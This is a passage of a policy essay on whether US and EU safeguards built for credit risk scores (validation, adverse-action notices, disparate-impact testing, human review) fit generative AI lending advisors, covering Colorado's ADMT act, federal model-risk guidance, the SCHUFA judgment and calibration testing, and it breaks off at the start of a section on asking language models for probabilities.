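# Regulating Generative AI Advisors with Rules Written for Risk Scores

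## Risk scores, generative advisors and the safeguards at issue

For decades, lenders, employers, insurers and hospitals have used statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job, a policy or a treatment. Most of these models produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to have a defined outcome, such as defaulting on a loan. Legislators, courts and regulators in the United States have put safeguards around such decisions, and much of the work of applying them to software has assumed that the software produces a score. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, systems that answer questions in ordinary language with a written recommendation have come into use alongside the scores. Some of the existing safeguards also work for written advice, some need to be redesigned, and some cannot be applied because they govern something that written advice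 does not contain.

Suppose a woman wants to borrow $320,000 to buy a house. She earns $84,000 a year, about a quarter of it from freelance work, and she missed a credit card payment eighteen months ago. She describes her finances to a chatbot and asks whether she should apply now, and to which lender. She applies, and the lender runs her details through a model that puts her risk of default at 5%. A third system, also at the lender, uses that score, her bank statements and her letter about the freelance income to write a page for the loan officer that ends in a recommendation. The officer then makes what lawyers and computer scientists call an allocative decision, one that gives or withholds a loan, job, home, treatment or similar good.

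The first and third of her systems are generative advisors, which use a generative model to answer open-ended questions with recommendations in ordinary language. The chatbot on her phone is a consumer-facing advisor, because its reader is making their own choice. The lender's page-writing system is a staff-facing advisor, because its reader is deciding about somebody else.

She is fictional, but her advisors have real counterparts. *How AI Is Rearchitecting Lending*, by the market-research firm Forrester, describes generated lending documents that contain a borrower overview, a risk analysis, covenants (promises that bind a borrower during the loan) and a recommendation. Covenants are mostly used in business lending, so the household version of these documents may come later. Forrester also describes a customer-facing assistant at Rocket Mortgage, but notes that most institutions are moving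 cautiously. *Lenders launch AI plugins as buyers become more trusting* (McNamara, 2026) reports that in September 2026 United Wholesale Mortgage launched a ChatGPT plugin that connects borrowers with independent brokers, so a conversation about where to apply can now lead directly to a broker.

### How many people ask

*Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. In an earlier KFF poll, 19% of those who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. These people may be using a chatbot instead of seeing a professional.

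Estimates of AI use for personal finance vary more, mainly because the pollsters put different questions to different groups. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* (2026), reported for Gallup that 18% of Americans who had sought financial guidance in the past year had sought it from AI, or about one in seven of all adults. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* (2026) put the share of adults who had ever used AI for their finances or investing at 25%. Far fewer had acted on what they learned, with 9% having made a decision about saving, budgeting or spending and 4% having chosen a financial company or provider.

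People like the applicant use generative tools for financial questions more often. PwC (2026), a consultancy that advises lenders, surveyed 4,100 people who had recently taken out a mortgage, home-equity line or car finance, or planned to. In the past year, 45% had used a generative tool for a financial question, and nearly a third of borrowers had used AI to research loans. PwC also reports that half of borrowers credited AI with helping them make a borrowing decision. The last two figures are hard to reconcile unless some borrowers counted tools on lenders' own sites.

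Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* (2026) argues that consumers are not demanding chatbots for financial advice at scale, and that companies mostly bundle AI into services people already use. The polls make the first claim hard to defend, though they also show that far more people use AI for financial advice than trust it. Kemp found that only 3% of US adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise about money. In Consumer Reports' own survey of 4,073 adults, 75% were at least somewhat worried that financial firms' use of AI might produce biased or unfair results, and 8% thought current law protected them adequately.

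Professional use is also widespread, but much of it does not involve advice about a particular person. Of the physicians who answered the question in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% used at least one AI application in practice. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes those who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis, which is closer to the loan officer's page, rose from 12% to 17%. The survey does not separate generative tools from other kinds. Of the mortgage brokers surveyed for AD Mortgage's *Technology in the Mortgage Industry* (2026), 76.5% used general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to National Mortgage News' *Mortgage brokers embrace AI but seek better tools, training*.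 The lender recruited its sample of just over 250 brokers partly through its own partner network, so the figure is a poor guide to brokers in general.

### How a lender builds a risk score

The lender begins with one task, predicting default, which it defines narrowly, for example as falling 90 days behind on payments within two years. It collects records of past loans, each with a fixed list of inputs from the time of application (income, debts, loan size, payment history) and a label recording whether the borrower later defaulted. That label is the ground truth, the known outcome against which the lender can check a prediction.

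A common and simple method is logistic regression. The model multiplies each input *x* by a weight *b*, adds the results to a constant, and turns the total *z* into a probability *p*:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitting the model means choosing the weights that make *p* high for the loans that defaulted and low for the rest. If the applicant's total is −2.94, her estimated risk is 5%. If the missed card payment contributed 0.6 to that total, her risk without it would have been about 2.8%, so the lender can state how much the missed payment raised her estimated risk. Many lenders now use more complicated models in which no single weight shows this effect, but the set-up is the same.

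The same inputs therefore produce the same score on every run, unless someone changes the model. Anything not on the list of inputs has no effect on the score, so her letter explaining her freelance earnings doesn't change it, although the earnings themselves are entered as a number.

### How a generative model produces an answer

The developer of a generative model, the organisation that builds it, first trains it on an enormous body of general text. The developer hides words from the model and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts them well. In the models behind most chatbots, the hidden word is always the next one. Engineers call this self-supervision because the text supplies both the exercise and the answer. This initial training includes no lending task, but the resulting model can handle many tasks for which nobody specifically trained it.

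The developer next tunes the model, training it first on examples of good replies and then on ratings of its replies by people or other models, which makes the kinds of replies the raters preferred more likely. A deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, can tune it further. For example, the applicant's lender might tune the model on the lender's own past credit memos.

The context is all the text the model is given when it writes, and a change to any part of it can change the reply. For the staff-facing advisor, the context includes the lender's standing instructions, the applicant's file, any policy documents the software has fetched, and the officer's question. For the chatbot on her phone, it is mostly whatever she typed, in her own words and her own order.

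The last step is sampling, which builds the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Suppose the loan officer's page so far reads "I recommend that you", and the model assigns "approve" a probability of 60%, "decline" 30% and "refer" 10%. If the officer runs the same file ten times, around three of the pages will recommend declining. The model continues from the word drawn, so after "decline" it will usually give grounds for declining.

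Operators can reduce this variation with a setting called temperature. Halving it from its standard value squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which in this example raises "approve" to 78% and cuts "decline" to 20%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which removes most of the randomness, though a slightly reworded question can still change the result. Many current models also write out reasoning before the reply. They generate it in the same way, so two runs can diverge well before the recommendation.

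### Predictive and generative AI

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the fullest account of what this difference means for regulators. It defines a system as predictive if its builders made it for a specific task, almost always by training it on examples with known answers, and as generative if they trained it by self-supervision for no particular task beyond the self-supervised one. This distinction is based on how people build the system. Others have based it on output, separating predictions from "content", and some legislative proposals have just added the word "content" to a list of things AI can produce.

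Wang and Barocas use the distinction to explain why the older rules could apply one set of guardrails to predictive systems in hiring, credit and tenant screening. These systems are all tools for making decisions about people, so they raise much the same worries about fairness and accountability. A generative model may write both credit recommendations and children's stories, and without a defined task, an evaluator has no obvious target to test against. Responsibility is also more dispersed, because the developer of a general model may not know that a lender has tuned it to write credit memos, whereas the builder of a model that predicts loan defaults knows what it is for and often works alongside the lender.

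A generative model is harder to classify when a lender asks it for a score. Suppose a loan officer asks for an applicant's probability of default as a percentage, and the model replies "5%". This looks exactly like a scoring model's output, but unless somebody has tuned the model on loan outcomes, the number has not been fitted to any past loans, and it may be 8% on the next run. Wang and Barocas hold that a generative model remains generative even after tuning for a prediction task. That seems right about how the model is built and supplied, but it is less convincing about testing, since a lender that fixes the question and the format can run the model on old loans and compare its numbers with what happened. For some safeguards, then, the form of the output matters more than how the model produces it. Wang and Barocas themselves advise regulators to target, in general, uses and consequences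 rather than technical design.

### The four safeguards

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski describes lawmakers in the United States and Europe converging on risk regulation, which typically assumes people will adopt a technology and tries to reduce its harms, largely in advance. She argues that it works best on problems that are easy to quantify. A 5% chance of default is much easier to quantify than a page of advice. That may be part of why federal guidance on banks' models and Colorado's law on automated decisions both leave out at least some generative AI. Where such laws don't apply, four safeguards matter most to the applicant.

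Validation is an independent check that a model's design is sound and that it performs as intended for its stated use. It exists because a bank that relies on a faulty model can misjudge thousands of loans before anyone notices, losing money and unfairly refusing customers.

An adverse-action notice is the letter a US lender must send an applicant after refusing credit or worsening its terms. It must state the specific principal reasons or the applicant's right to request them. The notice is meant to stop lenders from hiding discrimination behind an unexplained refusal, and to let applicants find and correct mistakes in their records.

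Disparate-impact testing checks whether a rule that is neutral on its face produces unjustified differences in outcomes between protected groups, such as those defined by race or sex. It addresses exclusion whether or not anyone intended it, as when a model marks down freelance income and one group depends on that income more than another.

In human review, a person with the authority to disagree with a system's output checks it before a decision is made. This is meant to catch cases that the inputs misdescribe, such as a stable freelance income that looks unstable on paper, and to keep someone accountable for the result.

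All four safeguards can be applied when the lender's model returns 5%. They are harder to apply to the loan officer's page, because a person already reads the text and makes the decision, and the text may differ from one run to the next. They are hardest to apply to the chatbot on the applicant's phone. If it tells her to wait a year before applying and she does, no lender has refused her, so no lender owes her a notice, and she does not appear in the application records used to test for disparate impact.

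## What the law counts as an automated decision

Each of the four safeguards depends on a legal definition. Federal credit law bases its definition on what the lender does, so a lender that refuses credit owes the applicant a notice whether a person, a formula or a chatbot prompted the refusal. Laws written specifically for algorithms usually define the software's output and how much it must count in a decision, and their duties don't apply to a system that falls outside either part of the definition. Such a law can therefore cover the applicant's risk score but leave out the loan officer's page or the chatbot on her phone.

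### Colorado's act and its exclusions

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but it replaced the law before it took effect. That law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, covered any AI system that "makes, or is a substantial factor in making" a consequential decision. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators dropped the old duties to assess and manage risks, leaving mainly duties about notice, correcting data and human review.

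The new act defines automated decision-making technology very broadly, as any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or recommendation, that people use to "make, guide, or assist a decision, judgment, or determination concerning an individual". Most of the duties apply only when the output materially influences a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minor factor ("non-de minimis" in the statute) and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or recommending. Consequential decisions are those about a consumer's access to or eligibility for something in one of seven fields, including lending, housing, jobs and health care.

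The risk score easily fits the definition. The loan officer's page seems to fit too, because recommendations are on the list of outputs. But the lender could point to an exclusion for tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information". The exclusion ends with the odd phrase "for human review of administrative processing". Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, has "human review or administrative processing" instead. With "or", a tool that drafts credit memos for an officer to check could qualify for the exclusion. With "of", the officer would have to be reviewing administrative processing, and refusing someone a mortgage doesn't seem to fit that description.

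The recommendation at the end of the page probably settles the point. A separate provision excludes summaries for human review only if the system produces no score, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. If the lender deletes the recommendation, the page becomes a summary, but the officer may still refuse the loan if it opens with the missed card payment and calls the freelance income unstable. The Colorado Department of Law's August proposal, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), defines "other inference" to include any opinion or characterisation, which would cover "unstable". It also repeats that tools used solely to summarise are outside the act. A generated summary of any length will characterise something, so a strict reading of the definition would leave almost no summaries under the exclusion, while a loose reading would let a lender avoid the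 act by deleting the recommendation.

The exclusion for chatbots covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, answer their questions or make recommendations, on two conditions. The technology must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, and it must have an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its output in such a decision.

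The applicant's chatbot meets the basic definition because it processes her data and its reply guides a decision about an individual, in this case her. But the exclusion applies if its supplier has a suitably worded policy. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, barred customers from automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review, but did not ban using the output in such decisions. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) has asked Colorado to accept a general prohibition in a supplier's terms of service.

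Even without this exclusion, the law would probably not cover the chatbot. Legislators removed "differentiated product recommendations" from the definition of a consequential decision, and advice about which lender to try looks like one. They also defined such a decision as one "made about a consumer", which does not easily describe a choice a consumer makes for herself.

### When a recommendation influences a decision

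The act lets the attorney general clarify what counts as material influence, and in August his office, the Department of Law, asked for comments on two definitions of a minor factor. The stricter definition exempts only a factor that is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", while the more lenient one exempts any factor that is not "a substantial factor". The department chose the lenient version in its interim draft of 6 October, which brings back, by regulation, something close to the "substantial factor" test that legislators had just taken out of the statute. Crenshaw (2026) supports that choice in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The law firm Husch Blackwell, on its blog Byte Back (2026), had expected this version to make it easier for businesses to argue that a tool falls outside the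 act.

Under both versions, the department presumes that the page materially influenced the decision if the page recommends declining, the officer reads it before or while deciding, and the officer then declines. The lender can rebut this presumption. According to Crenshaw, it can do so under the interim draft with evidence such as a consistently applied cut-off or an independent review of substantial information, so the act might well not apply to the page if the officer also went through the bank statements and the letter about freelance income.

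The August notice's stricter option offered better evidence for generated text, a judgment the officer had recorded before the output was available. An officer who reads four fluent paragraphs about unstable income before opening the bank statements may find instability there because the text suggested it. The output cannot influence a judgment the officer has already recorded.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A competent officer and a competent system will agree on most files even if the officer ignores the system, so the trigger "penalizes accuracy". He is right that agreement does not prove influence, but the lender holds nearly all the evidence about how its officers work and applicants cannot obtain it, which is a good reason to make the lender produce it. Consumer groups think the drafts are too weak, and EPIC, a privacy organisation that testified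 at the October hearing, warned that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. Another difficulty is that coverage can depend on how one officer handled one file. The act requires notice before the lender uses the system in this way, when nobody yet knows how the officer will treat the page, so a cautious lender will have to assume that every page is covered.

The department has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the rules the act requires, but a lawsuit may delay their enforcement. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department moved to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that this was the Justice Department's first intervention against a state AI law. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request. The order, quoted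 in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), also covers any replacement passed in the same session and protects conduct until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. In early October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was continuing and the pause was still in effect.

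Gibson (2026), in *xAI v. Weiser*, summarises one of xAI's complaints as being that liability for unequal outcomes would pressure companies to adjust their systems by demographic group. The new act drops the duty of care behind that complaint, so it is unclear how much of the case remains.

### The federal guidance on bank models

Federal bank regulators' guidance on managing the risks of models excludes generative AI. Three agencies issued it in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The risk score clearly fits this definition.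 The loan officer's page probably wouldn't, because it is prose, but one sentence of the guidance also expressly excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) as "novel and rapidly evolving".

The express exclusion removes more from the guidance than the definition does. A default probability that a generative model writes on request is a quantitative estimate, yet the guidance does not cover it. Read literally, the exclusion would let a bank take its most important credit number out of the guidance by replacing its logistic regression with a generative model tuned on the same loan records. The agencies seem unlikely to have wanted this. They excluded a technology, but if they had excluded prose output instead, the guidance would still cover default probabilities.

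The exclusion of generative AI has limited practical effect because the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies have told banks that ignoring it will not by itself bring supervisory criticism. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it does not address the non-bank companies that make a large share of American mortgages. The exclusion may also be temporary, since the agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Until it ends, banks have guidance on validating models but no equivalent for the page a generative AI advisor writes.

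### New York City and California

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission bias audits of certain hiring and promotion tools. It covers tools based on machine learning, statistics or AI that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" and that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. The law doesn't apply to mortgages, but suppose the mortgage applicant seeks a job at the lender. A generated page about her that ends with advice to interview her probably contains simplified output, because it includes a recommendation, however much prose surrounds it.

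The page is more likely to fall outside the definition because of its second half. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that weights a test score at 60% and an interview rating at 40% knows which counts more, but nobody can say what percentage of a decision came from four paragraphs the manager read before the interview. Employers also judge for themselves whether they are covered. In a 2024 study of 391 employers, Lucas Wright and colleagues found published audits from 18, and could not tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it did not apply to them.

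California's privacy regulator has written rules that businesses must also follow from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output for a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. If the lender's officer does all this, the rules don't cover the score or the page, but they would cover both if the officer signed whatever the page recommended.

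The factors in Colorado's lenient definition (review of other information, understanding of the subject, authority to decide) are nearly the same as California's three, although the two statutes read very differently and commentators usually contrast California's narrow test with Colorado's broad one. If the final rules keep these factors, the main remaining difference will be Colorado's presumption, which puts the burden of proof on the lender. California's rules will seldom apply to mortgage applications anyway, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers most of what a lender collects from a borrower.

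### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and national law. The word "solely" suggests that, as in California, a loan officer's signature would take the whole process outside the rule.

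The EU's Court of Justice made that result much less certain in December 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated this. The agency told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information to banks, which made the decisions. The German court that referred the case noted that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

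The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Much of its reasoning concerned the gap in protection that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant could not obtain an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would not have made the decision, and the bank could not give her one, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

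The judgment is about a probability, and a later court could confine it to probabilities, but its reasoning does not depend on the output being a number. If an outside company supplied the system that writes the officer's page, and officers followed its recommendation in almost all cases, the page would play the same role as SCHUFA's score, and the bank would be no better able to explain the page than the score. The argument is weaker for a system that the lender runs itself, because the applicant can then question the organisation that refused her. The court also gave no figure for how much reliance counts as strong.

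The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons", and others in areas such as hiring, education, insurance and public benefits. The list covers both the risk score and the officer's page, because a written assessment of whether a borrower can repay is an evaluation of creditworthiness. There is an exception for preparatory and narrowly procedural tasks, but it doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which includes assessing their economic situation. Deleting the recommendation would therefore help a European lender less than one in Colorado.

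A lender that adapts a general-purpose model for this use takes on the legal duties of a provider, the act's word for a developer. The consumer's chatbot is not on the list as long as its supplier offers it for general purposes, even when a user asks it whether a bank would lend to them. None of these duties applies yet. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

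### Whether advice is a decision

One could argue that generative advisors fall outside all of these laws because the laws govern decisions about people, and an advisor only gives advice while somebody else makes the decision.

The opening premise is true of Article 22 and California's rules, but not of Colorado's act, New York's law or the AI Act, whose drafters deliberately covered the recommendation or evaluation that feeds into a decision. Under those three laws, it does not help a lender to point out that the page is only advice.

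SCHUFA argued that an adviser does not decide, and lost. The court looked at how the banks used the scores, which a company cannot settle in advance by calling its product information. Article 22 covers only automated processing, so the judgment does not make decision-makers of influential human experts, such as a surveyor whose valuations a bank always accepts. Still, it makes the legal status of advice depend on how readers habitually use it, which can change even if the system does not.

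The conclusion mostly stands for the consumer-facing advisor, though for a different reason. These laws protect people from others who have power over what they get, and nobody exercises that power over the applicant when she follows the chatbot's advice to wait. The SCHUFA judgment does not help her, because it requires a third party who relies on the output in dealing with her. The position is less clear when a chatbot also helps borrowers reach a lender, as United Wholesale Mortgage's plugin does. A system that introduced some borrowers to a broker and told others that they were not ready would control access to a service, even if its replies were called advice.

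Another problem is that people ignore usage policies. Suppose the loan officer, short of time, pastes the applicant's file into a public chatbot, asks whether to approve the loan and follows its recommendation, even though the supplier's policy forbids this. This is plausible, since many of the brokers in AD Mortgage's survey used general-purpose chatbots.

Whether Colorado's act applies depends on the words "by a person". The framework that the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026) drafted for the legislature excluded chatbots not "intended to be used" in a consequential decision. The signed act has "intended by a person to be used". If the officer is such a person, the exclusion ends as soon as the officer uses the chatbot in such a decision, and the supplier's policy makes no difference. If the words refer only to the supplier, the chatbot remains excluded. A rule in the supplier's terms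 of service would then also release the lender from duties to its applicant, because the lender is a deployer only if it deploys technology that the act covers.

The reading that includes the officer is better. Suppliers do not need the narrower reading to protect them, because the act limits developers' documentation duties to systems marketed, configured or licensed for consequential decisions. Under the act, deployers also remain liable for discrimination when they use a system in ways the developer never intended, so legislators evidently expected such use. But CCIA is right that the wording leaves suppliers of general-purpose chatbots unsure whether its duties apply to them. The attorney general could resolve this with one example in the final rules.

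### The case for the exclusions

Without exclusions, a definition based on the words "guide, or assist" would cover an enormous amount of ordinary software. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) made this complaint about the act as a whole, and the legislators seem to have shared some of the concern, since they exempted calculators and spell-checkers by name.

The duties also suit a chatbot badly. Colorado requires an explanation after an adverse outcome, but the chatbot's supplier never learns whether a user applied for a loan, let alone whether a lender refused her. To find out, it would have to track its users' finances after the conversation ended. The act also requires deployers to keep records for three years to show that they complied. If this applied to every conversation about debt or illness, deployers would have to store very private information about the people the act is meant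 to protect.

Bank regulators had their own reason to wait. Applying guidance written for systems that produce estimates would have pushed banks to run its tests on other systems, where they may reveal little, and a bank that completed the checklist might have believed it was safer than it was.

Other legal duties still apply to systems that these laws exclude. Colorado's act leaves the state's discrimination and consumer-protection laws in force. A companion law on chatbots, described in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, forbids presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. It also requires protections for minors and procedures for users at risk of suicide, but it does not require anyone to check the quality of mortgage advice.

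Nearly all of these reasons concern the consumer-facing advisor, and they are much weaker reasons to exclude the officer's page. A lender that installs a system to write credit recommendations knows what the system is for. The lender also knows which applicants it refused, and it can keep each page in the loan file next to the score.

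## Validation against known outcomes

A lender that keeps the score and the generated page in the same file can review both two years later. One file shows very little, because if an applicant with a score of 5% has kept up her payments, the score might have been right, but so might a score of 1% or 15%. Thousands of files together show whether the scores were accurate. It is harder to say what they would show about the pages, and the supplier of the chatbot on the applicant's phone has no loan files.

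### How a bank checks a score

For fifteen years, the standard account of validation in American banking was the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly. Under this guidance, people who neither built the model nor depend on it should generally validate it.

Validators first check conceptual soundness, or whether the builders had good reasons for their choice of method, inputs and past loans. Loans made in one state during a housing boom, for example, are poor evidence about national lending in a recession. The validators also change the inputs slightly to see whether the score moves by a sensible amount. If an extra $100 of annual income raised an applicant's risk from 5% to 9%, something would be wrong with the model.

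The next check uses held-out cases, past loans that the builders set aside before fitting the model. A model can do well on the loans used to fit it by matching chance patterns in them, and testing on held-out loans exposes this. But held-out loans usually come from the same years as the others, so they can't show how well the model works when conditions change. In the full text of the guidance, the OCC (2011) therefore treats held-out testing as part of building a model, not as a substitute for back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual outcomes in a period that the builders did not use. Back-testing a forecast of default within two years requires two years of outcomes. In the meantime, banks are supposed to watch for early warnings, which for a mortgage might be missed payments in the first few months.

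Banks monitor a model for as long as they use it, because even a sound model can become inaccurate when interest rates rise or the lender starts to attract a different kind of borrower. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year and to track overrides, the cases in which staff disregard the model's output. If officers who overrule the score are usually right, the model probably needs rebuilding.

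### Calibration and ranking

Suppose the lender made 1,000 loans to borrowers whose scores were all 5%. If the model is well calibrated, about 50 of them should default. The number will rarely be exactly 50, and if the borrowers default independently of one another, its standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9

so about 95% of such groups would have between 37 and 63 defaults. A count of 52 is entirely consistent with a true risk of 5%. A count of 80 is more than four standard deviations too high, and would come up by chance about once in 30,000 such groups. The lender has had 60% more defaults than it planned for, and new applicants with a score of 5% may really have a risk closer to 8%.

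However, borrowers don't default independently in a recession or when a large local employer closes, so the 80 defaults are a reason to investigate but don't prove that the builders made a mistake. The OCC told banks to work out whether such a gap came from a factor missing from the model, another design error, or chance.

If 5% of all borrowers default, a model that gives everyone a score of 5% is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which borrowers are riskier. Statisticians therefore measure ranking separately, most often with the AUC (area under the ROC curve). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, counting ties as half. The model that gives everyone 5% has an AUC of 0.5, no better than random guessing, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

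Suppose a second model scores 500 of the 1,000 borrowers at 2% and the other 500 at 8%, and that 10 of the first group and 40 of the second default. This model is just as well calibrated, and its AUC is 0.66. Doubling all its scores to 4% and 16% would leave the AUC at 0.66 but make the calibration badly wrong. A lender that only wants to approve its safest applicants can manage with a good ranking, but one that uses the score to set interest rates or reserves also needs accurate percentages.

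### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance in April. It keeps conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and monitoring, but describes them much more briefly. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, lists what the agencies cut, including the detailed passages on early warnings, overrides and comparison with rival models. The agencies also dropped the annual review, and the timing now depends on the model. They put less weight on independence, saying that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is reasonable, since a separate department can approve everything it sees, but outsiders can check an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a review.

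SR 11-7 was also only guidance, though banks did not treat it as optional. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The new version is not enforceable, but a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit score would now probably have to explain why that was unsafe, instead of just citing the guidance.

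The change matters more for a generative model that reads documents and returns a number. SR 11-7 covered methods whose inputs were "partially or wholly qualitative" if the output was quantitative. A system that read the applicant's letter about her freelance work and returned a default probability would have qualified. SR 26-2 excludes such a system, so the bank must decide which controls to apply.

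### Checking the chatbot's advice

Wang and Barocas identify three properties that policymakers expect when a predictive system is evaluated, all of which come from the system having one defined task. The evaluation has a clear target, because the builders trained the system to predict something specific. Its scope is bounded, because the evaluators know which inputs the system will receive and what people will use it for. It is also reproducible, so different evaluators with the same data and measures get the same result. An evaluation of the lender's risk score has all three properties, but they are hard to find in an evaluation of the chatbot that told the applicant to wait a year before applying.

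The most serious problem is the target, because there may be no single right answer to check the advice against. If the prospective buyer waited a year, her missed card payment would be older and her records would show another year of freelance earnings. But she would also pay another year's rent, and house prices might rise. Two competent mortgage brokers could disagree about whether she should wait, partly because the answer depends on how much she minds being refused.

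Later outcomes don't settle whether a chatbot's loan advice was good. If it tells a user to wait and she later gets a good loan, nobody knows what a lender would have offered her a year earlier. Comparing her with users who ignored the same advice doesn't help much. Suppose the chatbot tells 1,000 people to wait, 300 apply anyway, and 210 of those get a loan. That 70% success rate makes the advice look too cautious, but people don't choose at random whether to follow it, and those who applied may have had the strongest finances.

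Lenders have a milder version of this problem, since they never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. But they see what happens to every loan they make, and they can approve a few applicants just below the usual cut-off to learn more. The chatbot's supplier normally sees no outcomes. It could randomly assign volunteers to different versions of the chatbot and follow their finances to find out which version left people better off on average by some chosen measure. This would be useful, but it would not show whether the advice to this applicant was right.

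Because of these difficulties, evaluators often test general capabilities, such as reasoning, with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions that have known answers. Wang and Barocas call the connection between such capabilities and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous". A model could answer every question about mortgage rules correctly and still fail to ask an applicant whether she had missed any payments.

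Her question also has no fixed list of inputs, whereas the application form fixes the inputs to a score. If she can mention or omit each of 20 relevant facts about her finances, there are 2²⁰ possible messages, or more than a million, even before the wording or order varies. She can attach a bank statement, or ask at the end of a long conversation in which each reply depended on the previous ones. Evaluators can sample from these possibilities, but they have to guess which ones matter.

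Reproducibility is easier to recover, at least in part. Two evaluators who send the chatbot the same message may get different advice, but if each sends it many times and records how often the reply is to wait, their rates should be close. Repetition does not help when the supplier replaces the underlying model or rewrites its standing instructions, so within six months of publication an evaluation may describe a chatbot that is no longer available. A business that buys access to a model can often keep one version for a while, but someone using an app usually gets whatever the supplier is running that day.

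American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article, argues that changes of this kind make traditional validation before deployment "nearly impossible". This seems too strong for the staff-facing advisor. A language model usually doesn't change until somebody replaces it, and a lender that controls the version can test the new one before switching. The 2011 guidance already called for banks to validate material changes. If a bank couldn't fully validate a model in time, the guidance called for telling the people relying on it and limiting its use. The argument is much stronger for the chatbot on the applicant's phone, because she can't choose the version and couldn't test it anyway.

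### Asking a language model for a probability

Validation is again possible, at least technically, when someone asks a generative model for a number, because a lender can compare the model's answers with the outcomes of past loans.

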